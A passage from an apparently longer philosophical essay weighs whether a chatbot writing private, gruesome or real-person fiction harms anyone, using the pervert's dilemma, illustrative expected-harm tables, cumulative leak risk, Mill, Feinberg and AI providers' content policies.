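The pervert's dilemma is a philosophical puzzle about a case in which no leak is possible. A man uses software to put a woman's face into a pornographic video without her consent. She can never find out, and the technology prevents him from showing the video to anyone. Many people feel that he has still done something wrong. Yet most people think it is acceptable for him to have a private sexual fantasy about her, and it is hard to say what makes the video worse if nobody else can ever see either.

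One proposed solution is to judge the practice as well as the single act. Men make most of these videos, usually of women, and the practice as a whole helps to degrade women even if no single video does. Ordinary sexual fantasies aren't part of such a practice. On this view, one undetectable video considered alone is no worse than a fantasy, but making such videos is wrong as a social practice.

The solution explains why people object to these videos more than to daydreams. It is less clear how it applies to one man's choice, since the practice would be just as harmful without his video. Some philosophers doubt that making such a video for private use is wrong in itself.

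A written story about Daniel falls between a daydream and a video. Unlike a daydream, it lasts and contains details Ruth may not have imagined, but no one could mistake it for a recording. Revenge stories about bosses also aren't obviously part of a system that oppresses bosses. If Ruth wrote hers by hand and burned it, the case that she had wronged Daniel would be weak.

She can't meet the dilemma's conditions on an ordinary chatbot account, because Daniel could find out and other people could see the text. So someone can object to the story because of the risk to him without deciding whether a perfectly secret fantasy could wrong him.

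### Expected harm for four requests

If even a one-in-a-billion risk to someone else ruled an act out, Ruth couldn't drive to the library to borrow a horror novel. The size of the risk has to matter. A simple way to include it is to multiply the chance of each bad outcome by how bad it would be, then add up the results for all the exposure channels:

expected harm to others = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + (p₃ × h₃) + …

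Here p is the chance that someone is hurt through a channel in one session, and h is how badly they are hurt. The formula covers only harm to other people, so it leaves out Ruth's own losses. It also leaves out Edmund's disapproval.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so every number in the table is illustrative. One point of harm stands for a bad half-hour. Each cell shows the chance of the harm and, after the equals sign, that chance multiplied by the points in the first column. The last three requests go to an online chatbot with its default settings.

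| Who is hurt, and how badly | Invented characters, local model | Invented characters, default settings | Named real person, default settings | Usable instructions, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer (1 point) | 0 | 1 in 100 = 0.01 | 1 in 100 = 0.01 | 1 in 100 = 0.01 |
| An unwilling reader (2 points) | 1 in 100,000 = 0.00002 | 1 in 1,000 = 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 = 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 = 0.002 |
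| The person portrayed (1,000 points) | 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Other users of the model (0.001 points) | 0 | 1 in 10 = 0.0001 | 1 in 10 = 0.0001 | 1 in 10 = 0.0001 |
| A victim, if the user follows the instructions (1,000,000 points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 = 10 |
| A victim, if someone else finds and follows them (1,000,000 points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 100 million = 0.01 |
| **Total** | **0.00002** | **0.0121** | **0.1121** | **10.0221** |

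When the characters are invented, moving from a local model to an online chatbot multiplies the expected harm by about 600, but the total is still tiny. More than four-fifths of that harm falls on the reviewer, so the provider could remove most of it by sending fewer harmless stories to its staff.

Putting Daniel in the story makes the total about nine times larger, almost entirely because he might find out. If the added privacy of a local model cut that risk to one in a million, the total would drop to about 0.001, roughly a hundredth of what it was.

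Running the model locally for privacy would lower the total for the instructions only slightly, from 10.02 to about 10. The main danger is that the user follows them, and she has the text wherever the model runs.

That result depends heavily on the guessed chance that the user follows the instructions. If it were one in 100 million, the total would be about 0.03, lower than for the story about Daniel. The guess should also include only the harm that the text adds. A scene in which a villain tips something from a brown bottle into the soup doesn't teach anyone how to make poison, though a working recipe might.

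The totals also don't show who bears the harm. If a thousand reviewers each have one bad half-hour, the total is the same as if Daniel discovers the story, but Daniel would suffer all of it himself, for someone else's entertainment. Someone could reasonably accept the first outcome and not the second.

### Five hundred evenings

A risk of 1 in 1,000 sounds negligible for one session. If Ruth writes on 500 evenings and each carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one exposure is:

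1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

For Owen's 300 versions of the lighthouse scene, the chance that at least one has leaked is about 26%. Someone who considers each session separately could keep dismissing the risk as too small until a leak was fairly likely.

Real risks aren't fully independent, since a stolen password can expose Ruth's whole history at once. If that were the only danger, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of any exposure would stay at 0.1% however much she wrote, but a thief would get all 500 stories. The expected number exposed would be half a story, the same as if each story had its own independent 1 in 1,000 risk. Deleting old chapters would reduce the damage from a stolen password, but it wouldn't undo earlier, separate leaks.

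Ruth takes a 1% risk that a stranger will read something grim. At the illustrative rates, a million sessions like hers would send 10,000 chapters to reviewers, so the provider can be practically certain that its staff will read grim material thousands of times.

### Four responses to exposure

The risk of exposure doesn't by itself defeat the self-regarding argument. It is a good objection to the argument as Ruth's defenders usually put it, because that version depends on her claim that nobody else would read the chapter, which she can't guarantee. But the same objection would apply to a diary, which a burglar might steal, and few people think that makes a diary a public matter. Under Mill's principle, exposure also only opens the question of whether to interfere. Someone who wants the chatbot to refuse still has to say who would be hurt and how badly.

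Others blame the storage. If a burglar reads a diary aloud in the street, people blame the burglar and tell the diarist to buy a better lock. Ruth's defenders can similarly ask for sealed hardware, shorter retention and fewer human readers without objecting to her chapter. When the characters are invented, the illustrative figures support this view, since most of the expected harm comes from the provider's own review.

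The best reply is that Ruth has to decide what to type before anyone builds the better system. If she knows the current one is insecure, she should think twice about what she types into it, especially if it could hurt someone else. Some forms of privacy also make crimes harder to detect, because a reviewer who can't see Ruth's chapter can't see a real kidnapper's messages either. Better storage would resolve the problem for most private fiction, but it wouldn't make a working poison recipe safe.

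People who live with everyday risks may prefer a threshold below which a possible harm doesn't count. This fits Mill's "definite risk" and spares Ruth from worrying about every remote accident. But many risks below the threshold can add up to one well above it, as they do over 500 evenings or a million users.

A threshold works better if each person applies it to everything a single decision covers. Ruth can reasonably ignore the risk from one chapter, but she should consider her whole history when she chooses her settings. A provider decides for all its users, so it should consider the total risk across them. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* makes the related point that the law may have to forbid every act of a certain type, including harmless ones, provided the type as a whole tends to cause harm. The working recipe might meet that condition, but torture scenes with invented characters have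 not been shown to.

Another view is that content matters more than secrecy. Feinberg imagines a man who enjoys torturing animals. When his landlady discovers what he does in his room, the shock puts her in hospital. He then moves to the middle of a 500-acre ranch, where nobody can see or hear him. The move spares other people distress, but the animals still suffer. Feinberg prefers to count their pain as harm, so the man's complete privacy doesn't excuse him.

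Ruth's chapter is gruesome, but the captive in the cellar is fictional and can't feel pain. The poison recipe could hurt a real person even if only the user ever reads it.

Critics can fairly reply that a rule about content is easy to stretch. A provider might start by refusing working recipes and end by refusing anything its staff find disgusting, which would be legal moralism as company policy. Secrecy also matters for the story about Daniel, whose risk falls about a hundredfold on a local model. The view is most convincing when "content" means what a text could do to a real person, not how unpleasant it is to read.

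### What "just for me" is worth

A chatbot can't check whether Ruth will show the chapter to anyone. It can only decide how much her statement should change its estimate of the risk, and that depends on who else types the same words.

Imagine 1,000 people who ask for a cruel story about someone they know, 50 of whom plan to send it to that person. Suppose that 40% of the honest users add "just for me", but only 10% of the harassers bother:

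honest users who say it = 950 × 0.40 = 380

harassers who say it = 50 × 0.10 = 5

Only about 1.3% of the people who say the phrase are harassers, compared with 5% of the whole group, so the phrase is useful evidence, but only as long as people gain nothing by saying it. If the chatbot started granting these requests whenever they included the phrase, word would get around, all 1,000 people would type it, and the share of harassers among them would be 5% again.

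Even if Ruth is honest when she says she will keep the text private, she can speak only for herself, and how much her statement matters depends on the request. The chatbot hardly needs it for a chapter about invented characters, because sharing the chapter would do little harm. The statement is nearly useless for a working poison recipe, since a poisoner would also be happy to keep the text private. It matters most for the story about Daniel, whose main protection is that nobody passes the story on, but a liar also has the most to gain from making the statement in that case.

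Mill thought about unverifiable purposes too. In *On Liberty*, he rejects a ban on selling poison, because people need it for legitimate reasons. He suggests that sellers could be required to ask buyers what they want it for and record the answer in a register, along with the buyer's name and address, the time and the quantity. The seller couldn't check the answer, but it might be useful evidence if somebody died.

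"Just for me" serves a similar purpose in a transcript. If the story about Daniel later appeared online, the transcript would show that Ruth had said she wouldn't share it, though not whether she had lied or changed her mind. But like a register, the transcript works only if someone keeps it, and that means keeping another copy of what Ruth wanted to keep private. That loss of privacy is harder to justify for a ghost story than for a purchase of arsenic.

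Ruth's right to read something doesn't oblige a company to write it for her. Mill allowed people to avoid those they dislike, and a provider that declines to write torture scenes isn't punishing anyone. He was less sure about businesses that profit from vice. He thought people should be free to gamble at home, but he saw strong arguments on both sides about whether anyone should be free to run a gambling house. A provider may similarly profit from Ruth's habit. However, Mill also treated restrictions on sales as a burden on the buyer. If the few companies that run the best models all refused to write the same harmless stories, Ruth would bear a real burden, even though each company was within its rights.

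Published company rules give little weight to whether a use is private. OpenAI bans reconstructing past mass attacks whatever the user's reason, so promising to keep the text private doesn't create an exception. Anthropic's policy prohibited the explicit writing that reporters found in a shared Claude chat in July, and would have prohibited it even if the chat had never been shared.

Rules like these are sensible when the danger is what the user might do. They are harder to justify when the characters are invented, because almost nothing then depends on whether Ruth keeps her word. A chatbot could write her chapter without believing her and still use "just for me" as a hint about what she wants. She probably wants a story that frightens her and doesn't have to please an editor.
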